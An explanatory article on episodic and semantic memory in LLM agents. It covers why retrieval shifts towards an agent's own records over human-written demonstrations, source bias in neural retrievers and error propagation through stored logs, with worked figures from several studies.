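# Episodic and semantic memory in LLM agents: when retrieval favours the agent's own experience over human-written demonstrations

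## What are episodic and semantic memory in an LLM agent?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks step by step in an environment such as a website, a set of software tools or a computer game. Many such agents have a memory, a store of text or code outside the model that the agent can consult before it acts. Episodic memory holds records of particular past tasks and grows as the agent works. Semantic memory holds general knowledge. In some designs, people fill semantic memory in advance with documents and human-written demonstrations (worked examples of a task that a person wrote or checked), and it doesn't change after that. Each time the agent starts a task, records from both kinds of memory compete for the same limited space.

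### From a task to a prompt

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. An agent runs the model in a loop. Software adds a description of the environment's current state, called an observation, to the prompt. The model then writes an action, the software executes it, and the result becomes the next observation. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that keep learning while they work, gives the example of a shopping agent. Its goal is "buy a laptop under $1000", its observation is what the product page currently shows, and its action might be a click on a link. The sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one attempt is called a trajectory, or log.

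The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, which Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) call being stateless in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. The past can influence the next action only if the software puts information about it back into the prompt, so a typical prompt holds the standing instructions, the task, the latest observations and actions, and some records from memory. Models accept prompts only up to a certain length, and Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that well before that limit, they use information in the middle of a long text less reliably. An agent with thousands of records therefore needs a retriever, the component that picks the few records to include in the prompt.

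Most retrievers work by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a separate neural network computes from a piece of text, and the network's training makes texts with similar meanings come out with similar lists. When a record enters the store, the software computes its embedding and keeps the two together. When a new task arrives, the same network embeds the task description, and the retriever scores each stored record against it, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

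similarity(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

Here q is the embedding of the new task and r is the embedding of a stored record. A score near 1 means the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The retriever then copies the k highest-scoring records into the prompt, where k is a small number the designer chose. With k = 3 and 500 stored records, only three can affect the task.

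Zheng and colleagues list two systems, Re-Prompting and STE, that choose demonstrations this way. Other systems add terms to the score. According to Sumers and colleagues, Generative Agents, a simulated town of LLM-driven characters, combined similarity with how recent and how important an event was. None of these terms refers to who wrote the record. A high score also doesn't show that a record will help, and Du regards returning the most useful records, rather than just the most similar, as the real bottleneck in large stores.

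Once in the prompt, a record works as an example. A model that receives two solved problems followed by an unsolved one tends to continue in the same manner, and retrieval just changes which solved problems come first. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, put the arrangement in one line:

a ~ π_θ(a | I, o, m), with m = Retrieve(M, o)

The agent draws its action a from a probability distribution π that depends on the standing instruction I, the current observation o and the material m retrieved from the store M. The subscript θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set in training, which this procedure does not change. If someone deletes a record, it stops directly influencing the agent at the next retrieval. Sumers and colleagues see storing text as a way to learn that takes fewer resources and less time than updating the weights, which partly explains why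 so many agents learn this way.

### Where the terms come from

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972. Remembering the morning you missed a train is episodic memory, while knowing that the last train leaves at midnight is semantic memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction from Tulving to LLM agents through cognitive architectures, which are older AI programs whose organisation was based on theories of the human mind.

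Soar, which dates from the 1980s, is the standard example. Sumers and colleagues describe it as having a working memory for the present situation and three long-term memories. Semantic memory stores facts about the world. Episodic memory stores sequences of the agent's own past behaviour. Procedural memory stores the rules that produce behaviour, each with a condition and an action, such as "if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace". Soar can write to all three, so it can add rules to its own program.

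Sumers and colleagues applied this division to language agents in their CoALA framework. Episodic memory stores experience from earlier decision cycles, such as game logs or input-output pairs. Semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and the agent itself. Their older examples of semantic memory, Wikipedia articles and game manuals, are read-only, but an agent may also add new knowledge from its own reasoning. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code, including any skills (reusable programs or written procedures) that the agent has added. They consider writing to procedural memory riskier than writing to the other two, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

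The three labels are not applied consistently. The Reflexion agent has a model comment on its failed attempts and stores the comments for later. One comment reads "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". Sumers and colleagues class it as semantic memory because it states a general fact about the environment. Du and *Procedural Graphs* (2026) both class Reflexion as episodic, presumably because the comments come from particular episodes. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of CoALA, which names the two kinds of memory but doesn't give them different rules for updating or forgetting, even though one holds lasting facts and the other passing experiences.

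Human memory is also only a loose guide to agent memory. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, borrow its vocabulary but caution that retrieved episodes are engineered records, not recollections. Somebody decided what the log would contain, how to shorten it and when to fetch it.

### The scheme of the 2025 roadmap

The version of the distinction that bears most directly on human-written demonstrations is the one in Zheng and colleagues' survey, which describes itself as a roadmap. In their treatment of retrieval, semantic memory is a "pre-defined, static database" that supplies background knowledge or demonstrations. Episodic memory is a dynamic database that changes after every task. Four equations describe the process. With the notation slightly simplified, they run as follows for task number i:

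1. m = retrieve(Tᵢ, Mᵢ)
2. (rationale, action) = G(Eᵢ, m, gᵢ, t)
3. μᵢ = process(Eᵢ, ξᵢ)
4. Mᵢ₊₁ = update(Mᵢ, μᵢ)

In the laptop example, the retriever first compares the task Tᵢ with the store Mᵢ and returns a record m, such as a log of an earlier purchase. The language model G then receives the text of the environment Eᵢ, the record m and the goal gᵢ, and at each moment t it writes a short rationale and an action. These two steps are the same for both stores, but only episodic memory has the next two. When the attempt is over, "process" turns its full log ξᵢ into a tidier record μᵢ, which might be a simplified log, a corrected log or a prose summary. "Update" then adds μᵢ to the store, and the next task begins with Mᵢ₊₁.

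The equations assume that retrieval happens once, at the start of an attempt, which Zheng and colleagues call common practice. A poorly chosen record therefore stays in the model's context for the whole attempt. The equations also include no test of quality, so whether a failed purchase can enter the store depends entirely on how the designer defines "process" and "update". The survey does describe several systems that save a log only after a success.

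Steps 3 and 4 form a loop in which the agent's actions become records that may shape its later actions. Du, who gives a similar pair of equations, regards this dependence as the source of both the power and the brittleness of agent memory, because one bad entry can affect many later steps. A static semantic store has no such loop. Its demonstrations may be poor or out of date, but the agent's mistakes can't get into them.

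Elsewhere in the survey, Zheng and colleagues describe semantic memory as taking in new documents and facts over time, so "static" describes the retrieval designs they had in mind and isn't part of the term's meaning. They also observe that most agents in January 2025 retrieved from only one of the two kinds of memory, and they recommend combining them. Only a combined agent can choose between its own records and human-written demonstrations.

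### Form and author

A record's form and its author are separate properties, and reading this scheme as "semantic memory is what people wrote, episodic memory is what the agent wrote" confuses them. A record is episodic in form if it tells what happened on a particular task, and semantic if it states something general. A lesson, meaning a general statement that a model distils from one or more episodes, is therefore semantic in form even though the agent produced it. The Reflexion note about the dishwasher is an example. A demonstration of one particular purchase is episodic in form, even if a person wrote it and the designer keeps it in the semantic store.

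The table below shows how the two properties combine. The descriptions of named systems follow Zheng and colleagues, except for Reflexion, where the description follows Sumers and colleagues. The other examples are hypothetical.

| Author | Record of a particular task | General statement |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A shop employee's written example of one laptop purchase | A Minecraft Wiki article that the agent GITM retrieves |
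| The agent's own model | GITM's log of a Minecraft task it completed | Reflexion's note that the kitchen has no dishwasher |
| The agent's own model, then a person | Logs that people revise or rework before storage, as in ART and ICAL | A lesson about refunds that a supervisor edits before the agent may use it |
| Another model | A stronger model's log of a purchase, copied into a weaker agent's store | A lesson about refunds left over from the model that ran the agent last year |

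The third row makes counting difficult. ART is a tool-using agent whose logs are revised by hand before being stored in a database. Because the agent produces these records and people then correct them, it would be misleading to group them with either unchecked logs or demonstrations that a person wrote from scratch. The fourth row can gain records without any new ones being written. If an operator replaces the model inside an agent, every record the old model wrote moves from the second row to the fourth, even though its text is unchanged.

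The record of who wrote a memory is also easy to lose. Ding and colleagues treat provenance (a stored item's source, date and processing history) as separate from the item's type. Han and colleagues list the loss of provenance among the risks of turning episodes into general statements. "Check the price filter before comparing models" reads the same whether an employee or an LLM wrote it. Unless the software labelled the statement's author when it was written, a later count of the agent's own records would miss it.

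### Plans and programs

From here on, "own record" means a record the agent itself produced from its earlier work. Zheng and colleagues sort these records into two kinds. In the first, the agent saves the log or plan of a completed task and later puts similar logs or plans into the prompt as examples. In the second, it writes its solution as an executable program, which it can call again or combine with others for a new task.

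Three early examples are agents that play Minecraft. GITM stored logs of completed tasks and retrieved them for similar tasks, alongside its wiki articles. JARVIS-1, which works with images as well as text, put its earlier plans into the prompt (the survey lists it under programs in one place but elsewhere describes it as reusing plans). Voyager wrote programs and, according to Du, saved each routine that passed verification as runnable JavaScript, with a plain-language description for the retriever to search.

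A stored plan is only an example, so the model still writes its own actions and may depart from the plan. A stored program runs the same code each time the agent calls it. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe programs as expanding the set of actions available to the agent, and plans as improving its reasoning.

### Useful adaptation and drift

An agent may come to retrieve more of its own records and fewer demonstrations, and judging whether that is good or bad requires a few measures. The availability share is the fraction of all records in the store that are the agent's own. The use share is the same fraction among the records that the retriever puts into prompts. The two can differ greatly, because a store may consist mostly of old logs that never score high enough to enter a prompt. The definitions below are based on the use share, since a record affects behaviour only if it enters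 a prompt.

Verified success is success confirmed by a test, a known right answer or a person, rather than by the agent itself. Grounding is how well the agent's actions fit the real environment, the task's requirements and outside standards. (Sumers and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that interact with the outside environment.) The range of methods is the variety of approaches the agent takes across its tasks.

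A rise in the use share is useful adaptation if it increases verified success without reducing grounding or the range of methods. Any other rise is drift. Drift in this sense is unrelated to what Du calls "summarization drift", the gradual loss of detail when software repeatedly compresses the same history.

Suppose a shopping agent retrieves five records per task. Over its first 100 tasks, 150 of the 500 retrieved records are its own, a use share of 30%, and it completes 60 purchases correctly. Over a later 100 tasks of the same difficulty, 400 of the 500 are its own, or 80%. If the agent now completes 72 purchases because of the retrieved logs, while still meeting the buyers' requirements and using as many different ways of searching, the change is useful adaptation. If it still completes 60, the change is drift. It is also drift if the agent completes 72 but has started to ignore the delivery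 dates that buyers ask for, because a log from an early purchase left them out and the test checks only the price.

The definition of drift is perhaps too strict in one respect. An agent that reuses its own plans might reach the same 60 purchases with half the computation, which its operator would reasonably call an improvement. The definition still counts this as drift because verified success hasn't increased, so a study that reports only savings in computation can't establish useful adaptation.

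## Why would retrieval shift towards the agent's own records?

Saying that an agent "prefers its own records" could mean that its store holds more of them, that its retriever ranks them above equally relevant records by other authors, or that its model follows them more closely once they are in the prompt. Each calls for a different fix. Writing more demonstrations helps if old logs have filled the store, but it helps much less if the retriever systematically scores machine-written text higher. Either the store or the retriever can raise the use share, and how closely the model follows a record matters only after they have determined what enters the prompt.

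### The arithmetic of availability

A store can fill with own records even if nothing in the system favours them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents through long sequences of tasks. One was EHRAgent, which answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches patient records. Its store began with 100 records that the researchers supplied. When the agent saved everything it did, the store ended with 2,411 records, and since nobody deleted any along the way:

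availability share = (2,411 − 100) / 2,411 = 95.9%

When the agent saved only its verified successes, the store ended with 1,012 records, and the availability share was 90.1%. The filter rejected more than half of the agent's work but lowered the share by less than six percentage points. The table gives the store sizes that Xiong and colleagues report for all three agents and the shares calculated from them.

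| Agent | Records supplied at the start | Final store, everything saved | Availability share | Final store, only verified successes saved | Availability share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent (patient records) | 100 | 2,411 | 95.9% | 1,012 | 90.1% |
| AgentDriver (planning a car's path) | 180 | 2,125 | 91.5% | 1,178 | 84.7% |
| CIC-IoT Agent (detecting network attacks) | 100 | 1,300 | 92.3% | 860 | 88.4% |

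OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the starting records for CIC-IoT Agent (the last row), so the agent's own records displaced another model's work rather than human-written demonstrations.

More generally, if people supply H records and the agent saves a fraction s of its n tasks, then:

availability share = sn / (H + sn)

With H = 100 and every task saved, the share reaches 50% after 100 tasks and 90% after 900. If the agent saves four tasks in ten, roughly the rate for EHRAgent under the strict filter, the share reaches 50% after 250 tasks and 90% after 2,250. Filtering slows the rise, but the share still approaches 100% as long as the agent keeps saving some tasks and nobody adds demonstrations or deletes logs.

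EHRAgent retrieves four records per task. If it picked them at random, all four would be the agent's own in about 84% of tasks with the store of 2,411 records, and in about 66% with the filtered store of 1,012. Someone who looked only at the prompts might wrongly conclude that the retriever strongly favoured the agent's own records.

This crowding depends on the demonstrations and the agent's own records sharing one store. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a robotics pipeline in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out manipulation tasks with the help of five human demonstrations. As the model succeeds, useful segments of its attempts go into a separate pool, so they make up a growing share of the total but can't displace the demonstrations.

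### Excess use

To find out whether a retriever does anything beyond reflecting the contents of the store, one can subtract:

excess use = use share − availability share

If the agent's own records make up 95.9% of both the store and the retrieved records, excess use is zero. If they make up 95.9% of the store but only 90% of the retrieved records, excess use is −5.9 points, and the retriever is returning supplied records more often than their share of the store would predict.

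Excess use is hard to interpret when the store is very lopsided. If the agent's own records make up 95.9% of the store, excess use cannot exceed 4.1 points. Suppose they make up 98% of retrievals. Excess use is then only 2.1 points, but the supplied records are 4.1% of the store and 2% of retrievals, so an average supplied record enters prompts about half as often as it would by chance. A preference is therefore easier to detect early in a run, or in a store deliberately kept balanced.

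Excess use also counts as preference only when the agent's own records and the demonstrations are equally relevant to the task. For example, a shopping agent's store might be half demonstrations about laptops and half its own records, mostly about phones because that is what customers now ask for. A retriever that ignores authorship might return 85% own records for the next hundred customers because phone records suit phone tasks. Excess use would be 35 points, all of it due to relevance rather than a preference for the agent's own work.

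A fair comparison needs pairs of records that describe the same task, steps and outcome, one written by a person and the other by the agent. If authorship made no difference, the agent's record would rank higher in about half the pairs.

### Other reasons for the shift

The phone example is probably the most common case. An agent's own records come from tasks its users sent, while demonstrations come from tasks the designer anticipated or happened to have data for. New tasks also come from users, so their embeddings will tend to be closer to those of the agent's own records.

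Xiong and colleagues' results contain some indirect evidence that an agent's own records are more similar to its new tasks than the supplied records are. The records retrieved for each new task were more similar to it when the agent could add records than when its store stayed fixed. Both runs started with the same supplied records, so the extra similarity must have come from retrieving the agent's own.

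Part of that gain comes from the number of records alone, since the nearest record in a large store tends to be closer to the incoming task than the nearest in a small one. If demonstrations and the agent's own records covered the same mix of tasks, every record would have the same chance of being nearest and excess use would be zero. Excess use rises above zero only if the agent's records match incoming tasks better than the demonstrations do. The operator may want this, since a log of a similar purchase is often the most useful record to retrieve.

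Deletion rules can then make the shift permanent, because some designs remove records that the retriever rarely picks. In one version of EHRAgent, the software checked the store every 200 tasks and deleted any record that had not been retrieved since the previous check. This left 302 records, compared with 1,012 under the strict filter alone. If the agent's own records keep a demonstration from being retrieved throughout one such period, it is deleted and is no longer available for later tasks it would have suited.

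Deletion could also lower the availability share by removing the agent's redundant logs. In that store of 302, the share fell to 66.9% if all 100 supplied records survived and rose to 100% if none did. Xiong and colleagues give only the totals, so the number that survived is unknown. For CIC-IoT Agent, though, a stricter combination of rules left 82 records in a store that began with 100, so at least 18 of the starting records must have been deleted.

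The wording of the query may also matter. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent's model writes a short plan for each new task, and that plan is the search query for three of the four kinds of record. A plan in the model's phrasing might well be more similar to records the same model wrote than to a person's notes. This is a guess, since the study's pool contained no human-written records.

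Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributes in a working agent. That would require logging who wrote every record retrieved over a long run, and no published study appears to have done so. The table above shows each source's share of the records available to the agent, but its share of the records the agent uses is unknown.

### Source bias

There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Researchers call this tendency source bias. They study it with ordinary passages, such as encyclopedia entries and scientific abstracts, because a model can easily rewrite these, which gives researchers two versions to compare.

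Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets. The datasets came from a benchmark called Cocktail, for which Llama 2, a model from Meta, had rewritten human passages while keeping their meaning. Both versions went into one pool, and the researchers looked at which ones each retriever placed in its top five. Their measure, with the notation slightly simplified, is:

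ΔNDSR@5 = (Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ), with wᵢ = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

Here i is the position from 1 to 5, and sᵢ is +1 if a person wrote the passage in that position and −1 if an LLM did. The weights wᵢ make positions nearer the top count for more. If LLM passages take positions 1, 3 and 5 and human passages take 2 and 4, the result is −0.28. Negative values mean LLM text ranks higher.

Five of the retrievers had relevance training, which uses pairs of a question and a passage labelled as answering it. All five had negative scores on each of the 14 datasets, although not all 70 results were statistically significant. Averaged over the datasets, each retriever scored between −0.099 and −0.115. A score of −0.10 means LLM passages held 55% of the weighted places, against 45% for human passages with the same content.

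The other eight varied much more. Among the five general-purpose embedding models, GTE favoured LLM text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on most of them, in one case by 0.642. The other three were trained on raw text without relevance labels, and one of them, Contriever, ranged from +0.280 on one dataset to −0.273 on another.

To check that relevance training was responsible, Huang and colleagues trained the three label-free retrievers on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with labelled passages. On that dataset, Contriever went from +0.280 to +0.012 and SimCSE from +0.384 to −0.053. Across all three retrievers and 14 datasets, 34 of the 42 scores moved towards LLM text. The exceptions were mostly cases where a retriever already favoured LLM text and now did so less, as when Contriever moved from −0.273 to −0.004 on HotpotQA. After training, 38 of the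 42 scores were negative, favouring LLM text, so relevance training seems to pull retrievers towards a mild preference for LLM text, whichever kind of text they favoured before.

Length could have explained the preference, because Llama 2's versions were usually shorter and some retrievers rank short passages higher. The researchers had another model write versions longer than the human originals. The preference then shrank, often by a lot, and reversed in a few cases, but it remained for most combinations.

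### How relevance training could teach it

Huang and colleagues think the cause is the retriever's training data. Passages that answer a question tend to come from well-edited sources, while the passages the retriever learns to rank lower are more varied, so the two groups differ in style as well as content.

One such difference is perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a high probability to each word given the words before it. In MS MARCO, labelled passages had perplexity 0.21 standard deviations lower than the rest, and LLM rewrites had perplexity 0.27 standard deviations lower than the human originals. Labelled passages and LLM rewrites also both used slightly rarer, more specific words. A retriever trained on the labels could learn to favour passages with these features, and therefore favour LLM text too.

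The mathematics of training shows why the retriever would pick up such a habit. Relevance training usually rewards a retriever for telling the right passage apart from wrong ones. Given unlimited flexibility, the best possible score for a passage with content m and style a, in response to a question q, is (apart from a constant that depends only on the question):

score = log [p₊(m | q) / p₋(m | q)] + log [p₊(a | q, m) / p₋(a | q, m)]

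Here p₊ is the distribution of right passages in the training data and p₋ is the distribution of wrong ones. The left-hand term is higher for content that fits the question. The right-hand term is zero only if, for given content, every style is equally common among right and wrong passages. Suppose a smooth style occurs in 60% of right passages and 40% of wrong ones with the same content. The best score then adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to any smooth passage and subtracts the same amount from any other, so a smooth passage ranks above a passage that says the same thing in another style.

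This predicts that the bias should weaken if right and wrong passages come from similar sources, and Huang and colleagues tested that. When the only wrong passages they used in training were ones labelled as right for other questions, the retrievers' average score was −0.023. It was −0.097 when they added wrong passages mined from the wider collection, and −0.109 when they used mined passages alone. This order fits the prediction. However, the researchers acknowledge that changing the wrong passages also changes how difficult the training is and how much the topics overlap, so they describe relevance training as a plausible contributor to source bias and not its only cause.

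### The rival explanation, and a dispute

An earlier account attributes the effect to perplexity itself. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text with nearly the same meaning, and the retriever ANCE scored the more predictable versions higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets.

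Wang and colleagues argue that this is nearly inevitable. Most neural retrievers start out as language models, and under simplifying assumptions, the adjustments that improve a model's word predictions go in the same direction as those that improve its retrieval, so making a retriever better would also make it more biased.

They also tried to estimate the causal effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression. The estimate was significantly negative in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But the method assumes that a text's source affects its score only through perplexity. With just two sources, the estimate amounts to the average gap in scores divided by the average gap in perplexity. If LLM text differs in other ways that raise its score, the regression attributes their effect to perplexity too, so it can't distinguish this account from Huang and colleagues' broader one.

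Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the perplexity account more directly. They took pairs of human and LLM passages with the same meaning and calculated perplexity from each retriever's own internal representation of the text. If low perplexity drove the ranking, the more predictable passage should usually have scored higher. It did so about half the time, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on a set of scientific claims. Huang and colleagues also found only a tiny correlation between perplexity and score, from −0.033 to −0.021 across some 57.6 million pairs of question and passage. An effect this small can still decide which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher, however.

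Low perplexity therefore looks more like one marker of the style that retrievers score highly than the whole explanation. The strong correlation in the temperature experiment doesn't contradict this, because it is between averages over many documents, and averages can correlate strongly even when perplexity is a poor predictor for any one pair.

Xion and Nejdl agree that relevance training on MS MARCO produces source bias, but they also found that the direction of the bias depends on the training data. They measure bias as the gap in ranking quality between the human and LLM versions, as a percentage of the average of the two, with positive values favouring human text. On their two datasets, Contriever scored +19.9 and +17.7 before MS MARCO training and −25.5 and −22.6 after it. They also trained four retrievers on human-written passages from NQ320K, a set of search questions with answers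 from Wikipedia. When tested on the same dataset, all four favoured human text, by between 32.6 and 96.4. Training on LLM rewrites of those passages instead changed Contriever's score from +96.4 to −49.7.

This result is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' account. They found that labelled passages had lower perplexity than the rest in nearly all the datasets where they could make the comparison, including one built from the same Wikipedia questions, so training on NQ320K would be expected to favour LLM text too. Xion and Nejdl leave open why some human-written training sets have this effect and others don't. The safest conclusion for someone choosing a retriever is that the direction of its bias depends on its training data and has to be measured.

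Retrievers that match words instead of embeddings also seem to vary in their preferences, according to earlier findings noted in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

### Corrections

Wang and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity from each score. Their method, called Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), needs only 128 example pairs and no retraining:

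corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

Here β is the effect from their regression, which is usually negative, so predictable text loses some of its advantage. CDC changed the ranking considerably, but sometimes corrected too much or too little. For ANCE on one dataset, a bias of −21.0 towards LLM text became a bias of +35.0 towards human text. On a set of biomedical articles, another retriever's bias shrank only from −73.4 to −37.4. Retrieval quality usually dropped by less than two percentage points.

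Huang and colleagues instead remove a direction from the embeddings. They take pairs of human and LLM passages, subtract the human embedding from the LLM one, and average the differences. The result, scaled to length 1, is a vector n that points from human style to LLM style. Each passage embedding v then becomes:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

This removes the part of the embedding along n and leaves the rest unchanged. On the 14 datasets, between 13% and 68% of the original bias remained, depending on the retriever. In a direct comparison on five datasets, 51.2% remained with this method and 64.5% with CDC. A direction calculated from Llama 2's rewrites also reduced the bias towards text written by Qwen3-32B in 23 of 25 cases.

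The other option is to change the retriever's training, as in the experiment with wrong passages from similar sources. That gave the weakest bias, but retrieval quality fell from 0.493 to 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's designer usually uses an existing retriever, so the corrections that work without retraining are more practical, although none of them changes how many of the agent's own records the store contains.

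### How much of this applies to agents

Source bias can affect an agent only if the retriever compares the new task with text that a model wrote, and in many agents it doesn't. EHRAgent compares the new question with the questions in its records. AgentDriver compares the state, goal and recent path of the car, and CIC-IoT Agent compares measurements of network traffic. The retrieved records also contain the agent's plans and answers, but the retriever doesn't use these for ranking, so their style can't affect which records it returns. Lessons and summaries are different because the model usually wrote the text that the retriever searches.

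Even then, the bias is towards LLM text in general rather than the agent's own text in particular. The experiments compared LLM text with human text, but did not compare text from different LLMs. Since a correction based on Llama 2 also worked on Qwen's text, the retrievers are probably responding to features that many models share. A lesson written by an earlier model or copied from a different agent would then get much the same advantage as one the agent wrote itself.

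The retrievers in current agents may not have this bias. EHRAgent and Kim and colleagues' coding agent both use embedding models from OpenAI's text-embedding-3 family, which none of the three main studies of source bias tested. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results in Huang and colleagues' experiment. All three studies used passages of ordinary prose, not plans, task logs or code.

If the bias carries over at the size Huang and colleagues measured, it would have a small effect compared with availability. At a score of −0.10, own records would make up 55% of what is retrieved from a store where own records and demonstrations are equally common and equally relevant, an excess use of 5 points. Applying the same odds to EHRAgent's final store would raise the use share from 95.9% to about 96.6%. Source bias would therefore matter most in an agent's first few hundred tasks, or in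 a system designed to keep the numbers of own records and demonstrations roughly equal.

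## How closely do agents follow what they retrieve, and what happens to errors?

Several experiments suggest that models closely follow the records they retrieve, including records that are wrong. This matters because a rising use share would do little good or harm if models usually ignored what they retrieved. The most detailed evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who varied what an agent could save while keeping its starting records the same.

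### Four rules for saving records

Xiong and colleagues ran EHRAgent on 2,392 questions about patient records, AgentDriver on 2,000 driving scenes and CIC-IoT Agent on 1,200 samples of network traffic. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. AgentDriver predicted a car's path over the next three seconds, and a prediction counted as a success if its average distance from the correct path stayed below a set limit.

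Each agent followed one of four rules for saving attempts. With a fixed store, it saved nothing and relied on its starting records. With "add all", it saved every attempt. With the coarse filter, an LLM decided what to save. For EHRAgent, this decision was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, while the other two agents used a separate prompt to have a model judge the attempt. With the strict filter, the agent saved only attempts that matched the ground truth. The study calls this human evaluation, but software, not a person, compared the attempts with the datasets' answers.

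| Rule | EHRAgent, accuracy (%) | AgentDriver, success rate (%) | CIC-IoT Agent, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add all | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Coarse filter | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict filter | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

For EHRAgent and AgentDriver, saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, and the strict filter was clearly best. The differences were much smaller for CIC-IoT Agent, where saving everything and saving nothing new were only three answers apart. Its results also can't be used for a comparison with human-written records, because GPT-4o wrote its starting records.

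AgentDriver provides an almost ideal comparison because its coarse and strict filters left stores of nearly the same size (1,161 and 1,178 records), and the agent's own records made up about 85% of each. The success rates still differed by almost 14 points because the saved records differed in quality. The availability share alone is therefore a very weak indicator of whether an agent is improving.

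The EHRAgent result with the coarse filter is harder to explain. The agent saved 1,781 attempts but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of its saved records must have held wrong answers. Its accuracy was still nearly double what it was with the fixed store. One possible reason is that a finished attempt usually contains code that runs on this database, which could help with the next question even if the answer was wrong. The study didn't test this.

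Performance kept improving over the run with the strict filter, but stayed flat or fell with the add-all rule. Repeating the comparison between the fixed store and the strict filter on AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced the same pattern.

### Measuring experience-following

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following, the tendency of an agent's output to resemble a retrieved record when the two tasks are similar. For each task, they measured input similarity, which is how closely the new task matches the one in the retrieved record, and output similarity, which is how closely the agent's new output matches the one in that record. For EHRAgent, input similarity was the highest cosine similarity between the new question and the retrieved questions, and output similarity came from a plagiarism detector for Python code.

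They then plotted the running averages of input and output similarity against each other. The two rose together as the stores grew. This happened with all three agents, and also when AgentDriver ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar solutions. Two questions that differ only in the patient's name need almost the same program, so a model with no memory would write similar programs for both. Running averages may also exaggerate the correlation, because each point on the curve shares nearly all its data with the point before it, and any two quantities that both rise as the memory store grows will appear closely linked.

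The AgentDriver measure may also not capture how closely the agent follows what it retrieves. The study's appendix describes output similarity for AgentDriver as a comparison between the predicted path and the *correct* path, with no mention of the retrieved one. If that description is correct, the AgentDriver plot shows that the agent was more accurate when it had closer examples.

To show that a record influences the output, researchers need to change the record while keeping the task the same, as Xiong and colleagues did in their work on errors.

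### How errors spread

Suppose AgentDriver retrieves a record in which it steered too wide at a junction. If it follows the record, it steers too wide again. If it then saves the new attempt, the store contains two bad examples of that junction, and the agent is more likely to retrieve one of them in the next similar scene. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

The researchers tested this by running each rule a second time. The agent retrieved the same examples, but they replaced the path stored in each one with the correct path, so any difference between the two runs must come from errors in the stored paths. A gap appeared immediately under every rule. It kept widening with add all and the coarse filter but gradually closed with the strict filter. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in the fixed store, and performance dropped rapidly within 500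 tasks. Together, these tests are much better evidence than the correlation is that a record's content affects what the agent does.

They don't show that errors keep compounding without limit, however. A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent retrieves one record per task and succeeds 60% of the time if the record is correct and 20% of the time if it is wrong. If the agent saves everything, the fraction x of its attempts that succeed settles where:

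x = 0.6x + 0.2(1 − x)

This gives x = 33%. With a perfect filter, every record is correct and the agent stays at 60%. With a filter that keeps every success but also lets through half the failures, it settles at about 45%. Performance falls while the agent's flawed records replace the correct ones it started with, then levels off because some attempts succeed despite a bad example. A widening gap over 2,000 tasks is consistent with either this levelling off or a continuing decline.

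Surprisingly, under the strict filter, the agent using its own verified paths did slightly better than the version using the correct paths after roughly 2,000 tasks, at the very end of the run. When Xiong and colleagues also deleted records that had led to poor results, it pulled ahead at around task 1,000. They suggest that the surviving records have outputs well suited to reuse. If so, the most accurate example is not always the most useful one, although this evidence comes from a single driving task.

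### Similar tasks, unhelpful records

A record with no errors can also mislead an agent. A shopping agent's log for "buy a laptop under $1000" might score highly in retrieval for "buy a laptop bag under $1000", but its steps for comparing processors wouldn't help. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay and identify it by high input similarity combined with low output similarity. They studied it by testing rules for deleting records.

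The first rule is the periodic check for records that the retriever rarely picks. If f(t) is the number of times it has picked a record by time t, and t′ is the time of the previous check, the record goes if:

f(t) − f(t′) ≤ α

The second rule looks at what happened when the agent used the record. The software deletes a record if the retriever has picked it more than n times and:

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β

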